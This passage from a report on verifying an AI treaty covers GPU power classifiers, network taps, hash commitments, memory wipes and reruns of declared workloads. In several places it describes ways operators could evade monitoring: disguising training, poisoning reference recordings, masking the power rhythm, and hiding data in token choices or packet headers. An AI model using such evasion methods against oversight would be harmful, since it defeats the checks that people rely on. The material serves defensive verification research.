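*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 with a similar current probe and 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling, all with one small model of 168 million weights. Kimpson fitted the software only to recordings of this declared work. The software scores how unusual each window looks and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold, which Kimpson chose using a second set of declared recordings. An alarm starts when three of five successive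 windows are flagged.

For each of five disguises, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 0.475 of those hours. There were no false alarms during the 0.475 hours of inference, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour (3 ÷ 0.475, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for inspections). Kimpson also didn't test diluted LoRA, the disguise that had most often evaded detection by the other classifiers.

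The reference recordings are the weak point, because an operator could run training while inspectors make them. In one test, adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of declared work made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, and no extra alarms revealed the problem. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and then test the monitor with known training that closely resembles the declared work. They should also record on several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the windows when the same chip did the same kind of decode on other days.

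Kimpson also tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. The one built using examples of disguised work detected training in all three runs where it shared the chip with inference, but it also labeled every window of honest prefill as training. The one built using only undisguised work mislabeled 2.4% of the prefill windows but completely missed one of the three runs. The sampling rate and workloads differed from those of the original experiment, so this isn't a clean comparison. However, an inspectorate would face similar differences at every new site, and it couldn't tell in advance whether to expect false alarms or missed training.

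An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means that work is undeclared, not that it is training. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The method is therefore better suited to a site where the operator has to declare all work than to one where engineers often experiment. An operator with hundreds of models would also need a reference recording for each kind of work, and nobody has tested how well the method works with so many.

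### From one chip to a data center

Attaching a probe to every chip would be a large engineering job. The H200 in these experiments is a plug-in card with its own power cable. In the common eight-chip servers, the chips sit on a shared board without separate cables, so inspectors would have to measure the whole board's power supply or have sensors built into the board. Nobody has tested whether one probe can cover several chips.

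The amount of data is also a problem at the original sampling rate. At two bytes per sample, taking ten million samples a second from each of the reference site's 100,000 chips would produce two terabytes a second. The rate 256 times lower would produce about eight gigabytes a second. A small computer next to each probe could do the classification and send out only the label. Operators would probably insist on this anyway, because attackers have used similar physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights, in attacks cited by Gargiulo and Kulp.

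The evidence on groups of chips is encouraging but limited to one server. Rahman and Tajdari tested training spread over up to eight chips, and their classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even when the disguises were new to it. They suggest that training on several chips is harder to hide because chips exchanging data leave additional traces.

Classifiers seem to work on new types of chip if the inspectorate has examples from enough older types. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on eight of their nine types and tested it on the ninth, accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4%, whichever type they left out. A classifier trained on one type of data center chip was more than 90% accurate on another, but one trained on a consumer chip was often wrong more than half the time on data center chips. All nine types came from Nvidia, so the results may not extend to chips from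 Google, AMD or Huawei.

Another way to cover many chips is to look for signs of training in a whole building's power draw. When thousands of chips train together, they calculate and pause at the same time, so the building's power draw rises and falls with each training step. Kimpson and colleagues simulated detecting this pattern. The timing of real training steps drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so they used a tracking method from sonar that can follow a slowly changing frequency. In the simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

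They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one evaded the tracker. The strongest version of that method hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the tracker still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small training experiments, the method required 93% to 267% more computation for the same result.

The main run in the simulation accounts for 90% of the peak power used for AI, while the slow prohibited run accounts for 0.39% of the reference site's. A rough calculation suggests that meters at a main switchboard could still detect the slow run. In-step fluctuations add up directly, but independent ones partly cancel, so the total for N independent chips grows only with the square root of N. If every chip's power fluctuated by the same amount, the slow run's 386 chips, fluctuating in step, would together swing 386 times as much as one chip. The other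 99,614 chips, fluctuating independently, would swing √99,614, or about 316, times as much as one chip. At the grid connection, the two swings would be similar in size. At a main switchboard with about 1,800 chips, 386 of them training, the rest would swing only about 37 times as much as one chip, far less than the run's 386.

Real inference chips aren't independent, since the chips in a server work together and demand rises and falls across the site. The run would be harder to find if its chips were spread across many switchboards. The simulation also assumes that swings in power reach the meter unchanged, but some honest operators flatten them, as Meta does to protect the grid. Other work with a regular cycle can set off the tracker. Nobody has published a test on the power supply of a real data center with training and inference running side by side.

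### Reinforcement learning

None of the chip experiments included reinforcement learning on a language model, in which the chips spend much of the run generating attempts at a task. A classifier would be correct to label that part as inference, but an inspectorate that relied on the labels to measure the run would undercount its compute. Suppose an operator uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning on a model that predates the treaty, and weight updates account for a fifth of that. Adding up only the windows labeled as training would give 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the limit of 10^23 for further training of such models.

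The closest evidence on reinforcement learning comes from tests on diluted training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught all the held-out workloads in which a model kept learning while it served requests, and 87% of the held-out workloads in which updates came between many batches of inference. This suggests that a classifier could often detect reinforcement learning when the same chips generate the attempts and update the weights. But developers may give the two jobs to separate groups of chips. The group that generates attempts would then look like an ordinary chatbot service, and only the network traffic that brings it new weights might reveal its role in training.

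The same difficulty arises when a model generates data on which another model will later train. Baker and colleagues expect such synthetic data to become a growing part of training, which is one reason they consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training and inference may become harder to tell apart by their signals as their designs converge.

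### Supplement or early warning

Baker and colleagues put workload classification among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider either too limited or too easy to circumvent to answer any of their four questions. Labeling a workload as training or inference doesn't show whether a fine-tuning run stayed below the treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP or what a model was doing during inference. But they make an exception for rules that restrict only large-scale development, where it can be enough to verify how much computing went into training and then examine only that part. Article VII is close to such a rule, so classification may matter more for this treaty than their list suggests.

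Others who work on verification would make a telemetry classifier the main early warning, mostly because it could be ready sooner than a system that identifies every computation, which would take new hardware. Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary telemetry to run their businesses. The classifier could also have a third label for possible training, which would lead to an inspection without having to prove that training took place. But at an error rate like the 3.1% that Rahman and Tajdari measured, most alarms at a large site would be false, and inspectors might stop following them up.

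The case for early warning is strongest for cloud customers, because the telemetry that companies already collect comes largely from the chips' own counters, and a state that owns the chips could forge those readings. To monitor a state, the inspectorate would first have to install its own sensors. Even then, a label of "training" would be a good reason to inspect a rack, but a label of "inference" would be much weaker evidence of compliance, since the best disguises fooled these classifiers about half the time.

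## Workload declarations and the network records that bind them

Sensors can suggest that a chip is training a model, but they can't identify the model or the data. The operator knows both, so Article VII lets the inspectorate require a declaration of what the chips are doing. A dishonest operator can declare anything, so a declaration is evidence only if the operator has to commit to it before knowing what the inspectorate will check, and if it has to agree with records from equipment the operator doesn't control.

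### What a declaration contains

To be usable, a workload declaration needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the work and get the same result. "Rack 212 answered customers' questions on Tuesday" is too vague to test. A declaration of inference needs the prompts, the answers, the model's exact weights, the chips involved and the time. A declaration of training needs the starting weights, the data in the order the chips processed it, the code and the final weights.

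Whether a result can be repeated also depends on technical settings. Chips round off as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a result and occasionally a word of the answer. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* lists what the operator would have to record to make the result repeatable: the type of chip, the weights in the number format used, how the operator divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes during inference, and logging it takes one number per step. Cankaya and colleagues add the random seeds the software uses to pick each word.

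A declaration should also account for every chip at all times, including when it was idle or broken. If the rules allow gaps, an operator can hide work by leaving it out, rather than having to make a false statement that a check might expose.

This much detail would reveal trade secrets and users' data if it left the site. Cankaya therefore suggests the operator keep two versions. The private version stays at the site and holds everything needed for a check. The public version gives only broad labels, for example that one range of network records is a chatbot's answer and the next is a file download. These labels help the inspectorate decide what to check, and it doesn't have to trust them because checking the underlying records would show whether they were right.

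### Fixing the record in advance

Suppose inspectors ask on Friday what rack 212 was running on Tuesday afternoon. If the operator has not already committed to a record of that work, it could run a harmless program on Saturday and present the results as Tuesday's.

A commitment prevents this. The operator puts its record through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code, and gives the code to the inspectorate. The same record always gives the same code, but even a small change gives a different one. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find a different record with the same code, so the inspectorate can hold the operator to its record without having seen it.

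An example from Cankaya and colleagues shows the whole procedure, with a device on the network cable doing the hashing:

1. Two users send prompts to a chatbot, which answers with 120 tokens and 70 tokens. Each token leaves the site in its own packet, the unit in which networks send data. The operator records the prompts and answers.
2. The device computes one hash for every 150 packets. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The next hash begins with the remaining 40 tokens. The inspectorate receives the hashes but not the text.
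3. Some time later, the inspectorate picks a hash at random, in this case the first one, and challenges the operator to explain it.
4. The operator looks up which prompts and answers the hash covers and discloses them to a guarded set of computers.
5. These computers rebuild the 150 packets, hash them and compare the result with the original hash.

If the operator has changed a single character of the record, the hashes won't match. If they do match, the computers can repeat the recorded computation. Under Cankaya's rules, an operator that can't produce the record fails the challenge outright, so a careful operator would keep backups.

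Covering more packets with each hash leaves the inspectorate fewer hashes to store but more data to go through in each check. One hash per packet would mean storing an enormous number of hashes, while one hash per month would mean going through a month of work to check a single hash.

Small records also have a privacy problem, because the inspectorate could guess the contents and hash each guess until one matched. A language model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so a packet with one token and otherwise predictable contents would be trivial to guess. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialized chip doing 200 trillion hashes a second could, within a month, recover any meaningful phrase shorter than seven tokens. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in a packet or hashing many packets together, which eliminates the problem at 100 packets per hash.

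The operator has to store everything the hashes cover. The same paper estimates the storage needed for a site of 100,000 chips, the size of the reference site, with each chip producing 2,000 tokens a second. Each token takes up about 200 bytes, nearly all of it standard formatting. A year of output would take up 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. Storing the tokens without the formatting would greatly reduce the storage needed, and keeping backup copies would increase it.

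### Recording what crosses the boundary

A commitment proves that a record hasn't changed, but the record could have been false from the start. An operator could relabel last month's chatbot conversations as this month's, hash them and pass every comparison. A rerun wouldn't expose this either, because the model would give the same answers again.

Network taps address this by hashing the traffic as it passes. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the taps cover every link between the data center and the outside world. Users' requests usually arrive encrypted, and a gateway at the site decrypts them before they reach the chips. The taps sit just behind this gateway, where they can read the unencrypted traffic. If the operator also encrypts its internal traffic, the taps hash the encrypted version, and the operator has to keep the keys so that the guarded computers can decrypt the traffic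 later.

The taps hash the contents of each packet but not the header, which holds addresses and other delivery information. Operators rarely keep headers, and a hash can't be reproduced if even one byte is missing. Headers also contain fields that can hold almost any value, so an operator could use them to smuggle data out. The design therefore includes a device called an active warden, which overwrites those fields with random numbers to which both sides contribute, much as in the sealed-envelope method for choosing servers. The warden also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because someone could otherwise encode a message in the pauses between them.

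With taps in place, the operator has to explain all the traffic that crossed the boundary. If it declares that a rack spent the month answering questions, matching answers must have left the site that month, and the site needed chips to produce them. The taps also record hashes of incoming requests and files, so an operator running reinforcement learning on separate groups of chips would have to declare the regular deliveries of new weights that this requires.

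The taps can rule out more undeclared work when the site is busier. If producing the recorded answers would have occupied 90% of the chips, the taps can't rule out undeclared work on the other 10%. The slow prohibited run needs only 0.4% of the site, so ruling it out would require recorded work that filled more than 99.6%, and few operators keep their chips that busy.

### How the operator checks the tap

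The operator will worry about a device that reads all its traffic and reports to a foreign body. The design by Cankaya and colleagues doesn't require either side to trust the other's electronics. The tap sends its hashes over a single optical fiber, and a splitter on that fiber sends part of the light to the operator. The simplest kind of splitter is two glass fibers fused together, so it has no electronics to tamper with, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope.

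The operator receives the same signal as the inspectorate and already has the original traffic, so it can compute the hashes itself and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The tap doesn't send time stamps, because their last digits could carry hidden information. Instead, each side records when each hash arrives.

A malicious tap might still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its light. To prevent this, the operator's device receives the hashes and resends them with fresh timing. That gives the operator a chance to alter them, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the tap for comparison.

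Nobody has built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues have a software simulation that handles about 39 megabits a second, thousands of times too slow for a large site, though other researchers have built active wardens for links of 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration. Stock exchanges already use taps to collect evidence for regulators, and the German exchange in Frankfurt has 60 of them, according to Cankaya. This is good evidence that taps can keep up with fast networks, but the exchange runs its own taps and isn't trying to defeat them.

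### Costs outside and inside the cluster

Taps on external links are cheap because little traffic crosses those links. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that a group of 256 chips serving a chatbot sends out less than one gigabit a second, which an ordinary network card can handle. A site of 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits a second. Even with a hundred times that traffic, parts for the taps would cost $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a site of that size, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add just under 0.01%.

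That figure covers only materials, not installation, guarding or the computers that check the records. It also depends on how much traffic enters and leaves an AI data center, which Cankaya considers one of the main uncertainties. But the cost could be many times higher and still be small.

Taps inside the cluster would cost more and reveal more. The table gives Cankaya's estimates as a share of the data center's cost.

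| Links | Cost | What the records could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center to outside world | under 0.01% | Requests, answers, engineers' commands, files | Hidden messages in permitted traffic |
| Chips to storage | 0.3–0.5% | Which models and data the chips load, and when they save new weights | Volume of data; weakened light signals |
| Chip to chip, optical links only | 0.2–1.5% | Samples of the corrections that chips exchange in training | Very high speeds; some traffic never leaves copper cables |

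Chips exchange so much data that nobody could store all of it, so a tap on their network would have to take random samples. A user wouldn't notice if the tap delayed an answer by a few milliseconds, but chips that are training together would have to wait at every step. An optical splitter adds no delay, but it weakens the signal, and engineers don't yet know whether the fastest links can tolerate the loss.

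Copper cables, which connect chips within a rack in many recent designs, are even harder to tap because no simple splitter works on them. A tap would have to read the electrical signal and send it on, or the network switch maker would have to build in a copying function. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin, and thinks the problem will grow as copper-connected groups get larger. Google's groups of AI chips are also difficult because some contain more than 9,000 chips, enough to complete a large training run without sending anything to another group.

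An inspectorate can avoid some of this by drawing tighter boundaries. Cankaya proposes isolating chips in groups of a few hundred, with each group behind its own tap. The fast traffic needed for inference would stay inside a group, while traffic from training across several groups would pass through the taps. The operator would need to remove the fast cables between groups, and inspectors would have far more boundaries to guard.

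### Attestation by the chips

A chip could also report what it is running, a process engineers call attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. On request, the chip hashes its settings and software, then uses that key to sign the result together with a fresh random number from the person asking, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.

Parts of this already exist. Aarne explains that current attestation can prove a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates, and that a related technology can prove which code runs in a protected area of the chip. NVIDIA's attestation for servers with eight H100s or H200s covers both the chips and the switches connecting them.

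Attestation would provide evidence about work that stays inside the site, which external taps don't provide. If every chip could prove that it ran only approved inference software, the inspectorate wouldn't need to infer this from traffic. However, a program that accepts new instructions while it runs could be doing almost anything, so the inspectorate would have to approve only narrow programs for the proof to be informative.

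Rival states have good reasons to distrust these proofs. China might suspect that an American manufacturer had given the US government copies of the keys, which would let an American operator forge any report. The United States might worry that Chinese engineers with unlimited access to a chip could extract its key. Opening a few chips wouldn't resolve these suspicions. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities that control its transistors. The circuit layout stayed the same, and the change was almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

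Attestation also depends on physical control of the chips because, as Scher and colleagues point out, owners could decline to install the required software on chips whose location nobody knows. Attestation could still add a check on the taps where both sides accept the chips.

### Limiting what the chips can do

The inspectorate can also use the operating limits in Article VII to make prohibited training harder, which reduces how much it has to prove from the records.

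If the bandwidth cap were 10 megabytes a second per rack, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight. Ordinary training sends such updates every few seconds. At 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the If Anyone Builds It draft treats separate machines as one cluster, the same update would take a little over five minutes.

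Inference could mostly continue under the limit. Based on Cankaya's figures, a rack of 32 chips serving a chatbot would send about 12 megabytes a second, which is slightly over the limit, but nearly all of that data is formatting the operator could remove. Services that generate video would need more bandwidth. The operator would also have to fit each model within a single rack, because inference divided between racks can involve large transfers.

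To enforce the limit, inspectors would have the operator remove the fast back-end cables between racks and put a slow physical link on the front-end network. The slow link is needed because the front-end network is also far faster than 10 megabytes a second.

Low-communication training is the main challenge to such limits. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges compressed updates with the other groups. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained this way by 20 groups that exchanged updates every 30 steps, with each update compressed to about 1/146 of its original size. If a trillion-weight model used the same compression and schedule, sending each update would take about 46 minutes at 10 megabytes a second. With ten-second steps, training would run about ten times slower than without the limit, instead of thousands of times slower.

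Nobody has shown that these methods work as well with thousands of racks, which is reassuring for the largest models, but the slow prohibited run at the reference site needs only about a dozen. Models near the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would also typically have closer to a hundred billion weights than a trillion, so their updates would be smaller. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* restricts research on distributed training for this reason, though it can't withdraw methods already public.

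A limit on communication between racks also doesn't restrict training within a single rack. At the reference site's efficiency, a rack of 32 H100s would take about a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 36 days to reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of older models. Racks of newer chips would be faster.

A cap on how fast the chips calculate would affect this case too. Chips serving a chatbot average about a tenth of the reference site's rate. If the inspectorate capped every chip at twice that average, the slow run would need 1,930 chips instead of 386. Users would wait longer for answers to long prompts, because reading those prompts takes a burst of calculation. A cap on memory speed seems less useful against training, because generating answers depends on fast memory even more than training does. Both caps would probably be settings on the operator's own chips, so they would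 depend on attestation.

### Wiping the memory

Connection limits work better if the inspectorate also has the racks' memory erased from time to time. A rack that is secretly training builds up changes to the model, and a wipe destroys any it hasn't yet sent elsewhere. It is hard to prove that the operator erased everything.

*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes a wiping method that Amodo Design, an engineering company, has tested. The operator fills the memory with data computed from a random number that the inspectorate supplies. The inspectorate then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer, which is enough time to read the data but not to recompute it or fetch it from far away. If the operator can answer for every location, the memory has no room for anything else. The operator must fill all the memory at once, because otherwise it could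 move hidden data from one part to another during the wipe.

The engineers ran the method on a small Raspberry Pi computer and measured its speed on a server with H200 chips. They scaled up the H200 results to estimate that wiping the chip memory and main memory of one GB200 server would take 43 minutes. This figure is a correction, because their original calculation left out part of the security requirement.

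Disks are much slower. The test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full, so writing one terabyte took about an hour and a half. At that rate, the 15 terabytes in a GB200 server could take more than 24 hours. Writing to several disks in parallel might help, but the team hasn't tested this yet.

A wipe always leaves some memory unerased, because the computer needs software to carry it out. On the Raspberry Pi, the method erased the whole attached disk and more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of main memory. samdorey projects that using a minimal version of Linux would leave less than one gigabyte unerased on large systems, but the software that runs the AI chips may take up more. An update to a trillion-weight model wouldn't fit in one gigabyte, though a small set of added weights could. Solid-state drives contain spare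 capacity that the rest of the computer can't normally reach, so a wipe run from the computer would miss it. Network switches also have memory.

A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of the operator's computing time, which might be acceptable. A 24-hour wipe couldn't happen daily, so the operator would have to keep its disks outside the racks. It would also need a fast way to reload approved models after each wipe. Reloading a trillion-weight model through a link of 10 megabytes a second would take another 28 hours.

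### What the records leave out

A matching hash shows that a record is authentic, but the contents still have to be examined to determine whether the work was allowed. An operator could accurately record a prohibited training run, or a long series of chatbot conversations about forbidden research. The guarded computers could screen the disclosed samples automatically, and Cankaya notes that they could rescreen old records with better software. A cheater would then have to anticipate how future software might detect the violation.

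Permitted traffic can also hide data. A rerun may have to tolerate small differences in a model's output, which leaves the operator some freedom to choose words that carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way. At the reference site's full output, that would be 20 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under five days. Exactly repeatable computation would remove most of this hidden capacity. Their design doesn't limit hidden data coming in, because users' prompts can contain anything.

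Taps don't record data that bypasses them. A technician could carry out a disk, or a hidden transmitter could send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming could realistically hold such signals below about a kilobit a second, though not stop them entirely. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send, so a smuggled disk is the bigger concern.

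The draft treaty prohibits the training itself, even if the model never leaves the site. A training run that starts and finishes behind the external taps may produce no unusual traffic. Unless the inspectorate can show that the declared work left too little computing time for such a run, it might find out only when someone uses the finished model.

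## Rerunning declared workloads

Rerunning declared work tests whether the operator made it up. An operator that secretly trains a model on chips it declares as chatbot servers has no chatbot answers from that time to report, so it has to invent them. The inspectorate picks a piece of declared work at random, computes it again from the declared inputs and compares the result with the record. Scher and Thiergart think partial reruns would very likely stay useful even if AI systems came to be built quite differently, because only the details of the procedure would have to change.

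### One rerun from start to finish

Suppose the operator has declared a week of chatbot service and the inspectorate holds the hashes from its network taps. On Friday the two sides together draw a random number that selects one chip and one second of the week, say a chip in rack 212 at 14:06:31 on Tuesday. The operator looks up which answers that chip was generating, then sends the prompts, answers, model weights, software and technical settings over a one-way link to a sealed set of computers. These computers first check the traffic record against the taps' hashes.

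The computers then repeat the work. In Cankaya's design, each side has its own equipment in the sealed facility and doesn't have to trust the other's. The inspectorate's equipment consists of a very simple controller, which it trusts, and a fast AI chip, which it doesn't. The controller gives the chip the inputs but withholds the declared output, so a sabotaged chip can't copy the expected answer and has to do the computation to pass.

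The controller compares the chip's result with the declared one, and the operator's equipment repeats the comparison. The only message that leaves the facility is "match" or "no match", and the operator sees it first. Someone could still leak a secret by causing failures on purpose and sending out one bit with each. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

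### Why identical programs can disagree

This procedure assumes that an honest rerun gives the same result as the original, which often isn't true. The reason is rounding. Imagine a chip that keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits than this, but they add up thousands of products to get each number in each layer of a model, and several things change the order:

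- Different types of chip group the additions differently. The A100's matrix units, for example, add eight products at a time to a running total.
- The software chooses among many kernels, small programs that each do one operation such as multiplying two matrices. An update can change which kernel it picks.
- The choice of kernel also depends on the batch size, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the chatbot.
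- In a race condition, several parallel threads add to the same number in memory, in whatever order they happen to finish. That order can differ every time, even on the same chip.

A change in the last digit usually has no visible effect. But when two candidate words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion weights the same prompt 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to always pick the most likely word.

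Training is even more sensitive. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that small discrepancies can build up over a run until the final weights differ, so an auditor who repeats a correct computation may not get a match. A cheating operator could then blame every mismatch on rounding.

### Repeating the exact arithmetic

One remedy is software that always adds numbers in the same order. In September 2025, Thinking Machines traced most of the variation to batch size and published kernels whose results don't depend on it. A model with eight billion weights gave 1,000 identical answers using these kernels. Estimates of the slowdown differ, probably because they measure different things. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that the reduction fell to about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, improved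 it. Naci Cankaya, who works at MIRI, cites a loss of about 20% for the same kernels.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since built its V4 models on kernels of this kind. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), DeepSeek's technical report describes the overhead as minimal overall and negligible for generating answers. If so, the early overhead was high mostly because the engineering was unfinished.

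*LLM-42* (2026) saves effort by making only selected requests reproducible, such as those meant for an audit. That suits a company checking its own service, but it wouldn't suit an inspectorate that chooses its samples afterward, because the operator must not know in advance which requests will be checked.

Cankaya's experiments suggest that operators may not need special software. They used unmodified versions of two common programs for running models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on Nvidia chips rented from two cloud companies. Repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, as long as the technical settings in the operator's declaration, including the batch size, stayed the same. Two A100s rented from different companies also gave identical results.

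The exceptions were some models compressed to whole-number formats. One model with eight billion weights gave varying results with a kernel that contained a race condition, but identical results with a different kernel. An inspectorate could forbid such kernels, since Cankaya says race conditions have become rare in modern inference software.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. It reproduced the internal numbers of a four-billion-weight model exactly for four types of Nvidia chip. In one test on the attention block, the most complicated part of the model, none of 71 million numbers differed. An inspectorate could therefore check an H100's work without owning one, using processors from a supplier it trusts. The program covers only Nvidia chips and doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each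 token and include most of the leading models.

Exact reruns can also expose some hidden work. If an operator declares a batch of 32 requests but adds 32 of its own, the larger batch may change the rounding in the declared answers. This test doesn't always work, because neighboring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the chips read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek's kernels would remove all of this evidence, since they are designed to keep batch size from affecting results. Cankaya notes that an agreement could require operators to use kernels whose results do depend on batch size.

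### Allowing for small differences

The other remedy is to accept a near match and measure how close it is. Karvonen and colleagues developed DiFR (short for "divergence from reference") to let customers check whether a company is running the model it advertises.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software usually adds random noise to the scores, so that answers vary, and picks the highest total:

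total = model's score + temperature × noise.

The temperature setting controls how varied the answers are. The noise comes from a random seed, so both sides add the same noise if they use the same seed. The checker runs the recorded prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and calculates the totals for each position. The deviation is the gap between the highest total and the recorded token's total, so it is zero when the recorded token has the highest total. Rounding causes small gaps, whereas a different model causes many large ones.

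When the seeds matched, over 98% of tokens agreed exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. The checker averages the deviations over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs. To test the method, Karvonen and colleagues secretly replaced models with versions compressed to 4 bits per weight. A 300-token sample from a compressed model had a higher deviation than an honest sample more than 99.9% of the time.

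This kind of cheating matters to a treaty because a compressed model needs less memory and can run on fewer chips. An operator that declared the full model but served the compressed one could use the chips it saved for something else.

Checking an answer also takes less computing time than generating it. The checker can feed in the whole text at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say often processes tokens three to five times faster than generating them one at a time. This changes the rounding slightly, so it works better with a method that allows small differences than with one that requires identical bits.

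A second version of DiFR needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The operator supplies a short fingerprint of the numbers the model computes internally, and the checker recomputes it. A matching fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text. The operator could write any text and run it through the model to produce a valid fingerprint, so an inspectorate would still need to check that the model generated the tokens.

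Karvonen and colleagues had to allow for more honest variation when the operator and the checker might be using different types of chip, and for one model this made a small change in sampling temperature hard to detect. Any variation the checker allows also leaves room for hidden messages in the answers. Karvonen and colleagues still expect to need statistical methods where operators use many kinds of hardware and software. An inspectorate might start with DiFR and move to exact matching as operators learn to keep the necessary records.

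### Rerunning a stretch of training

The inspectorate checks a training run by having only part of it repeated. During training, the operator saves complete copies of the training state, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and gives the inspectorate a hash of each one. The inspectorate picks two neighboring checkpoints. The sealed computers load the earlier one along with the data, code and random seeds used between the two, repeat the training steps and hash the resulting weights. If the operator told the truth, this hash matches the one for the later checkpoint.

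Besides the weights, a checkpoint has to include the optimizer's running averages of earlier corrections. The optimizer is the part of the program that decides how far to move each weight, and training can't resume exactly without its averages.

A permitted run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP might have 50,000 steps of 10^19 FLOP each. If the operator saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the checkpoints divide the run into 500 stretches of 10^21 FLOP. Eighty H100s would need about three and a half hours to repeat one stretch. Each stretch starts where the previous one ended, so the stretches form a chain back to the starting weights. The inspectorate has to check those weights as well, since an operator could otherwise start from a model it had already trained in secret.

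Random reruns would probably miss a single substitution. If the operator swapped in weights from a secret run at one point, only one stretch in 500 would fail, and ten random reruns would have a 2% chance of including it. The sealed computers should therefore also compare every pair of neighboring checkpoints and rerun the stretches where the weights changed most.

The strongest objection is that training is much harder to reproduce than inference. Cankaya didn't test training, and warns that the backward pass and the exchange of corrections between chips can introduce race conditions in several places. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) found a particularly difficult case, in which several chips share each matrix multiplication and constantly have to add up their partial results. Doing this in a fixed order with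 existing software reduced the bandwidth between the chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing a new kernel for it.

Exact reproducibility adds much less overhead with other ways of dividing the work. In the same paper, training a seven-billion-weight model on eight H100s, with the weights divided among the chips, took 1.6% to 8.2% longer when it was exactly reproducible. Cankaya, citing DeepSeek, says that leading developers already prefer reproducible methods because they make training more stable. Thinking Machines reportedly puts the overhead in its own training runs at about 5%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes a joint project in which the SGLang team made reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

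The most complete demonstration is *OPEN-1B* (2026), which trained a language model so that every operation in training gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. The data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps are public, and anyone can rerun any step on an ordinary computer, including an Apple laptop. A single device can replay the exchanges between many chips in sequence. However, the model is small, and its matrix multiplications ran several times slower than with standard software.

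An inspectorate doesn't need that much. It could own the same type of chip as the operator, and because every rerun starts from a saved checkpoint, rounding errors have little time to build up. The treaty also reduces the problem by prohibiting the largest runs. MIRI estimates that a permitted run costs up to about a million dollars, and the inspectorate could require reproducible software before approving it. Even if that doubled the cost, the burden would be modest compared with the rest of the treaty. The objection is stronger against an agreement that lets companies keep training their largest models.

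### How many reruns are enough

The inspectorate can calculate how many reruns it needs if it samples by computing time rather than by record. Suppose an operator files a million records, of which 999,999 describe short conversations and one falsely describes a job that took 10^24 FLOP. Picking records at random would almost never find the false one. Picking a random chip and a random second gives every unit of computing the same chance of selection, so a larger violation is more likely to be found.

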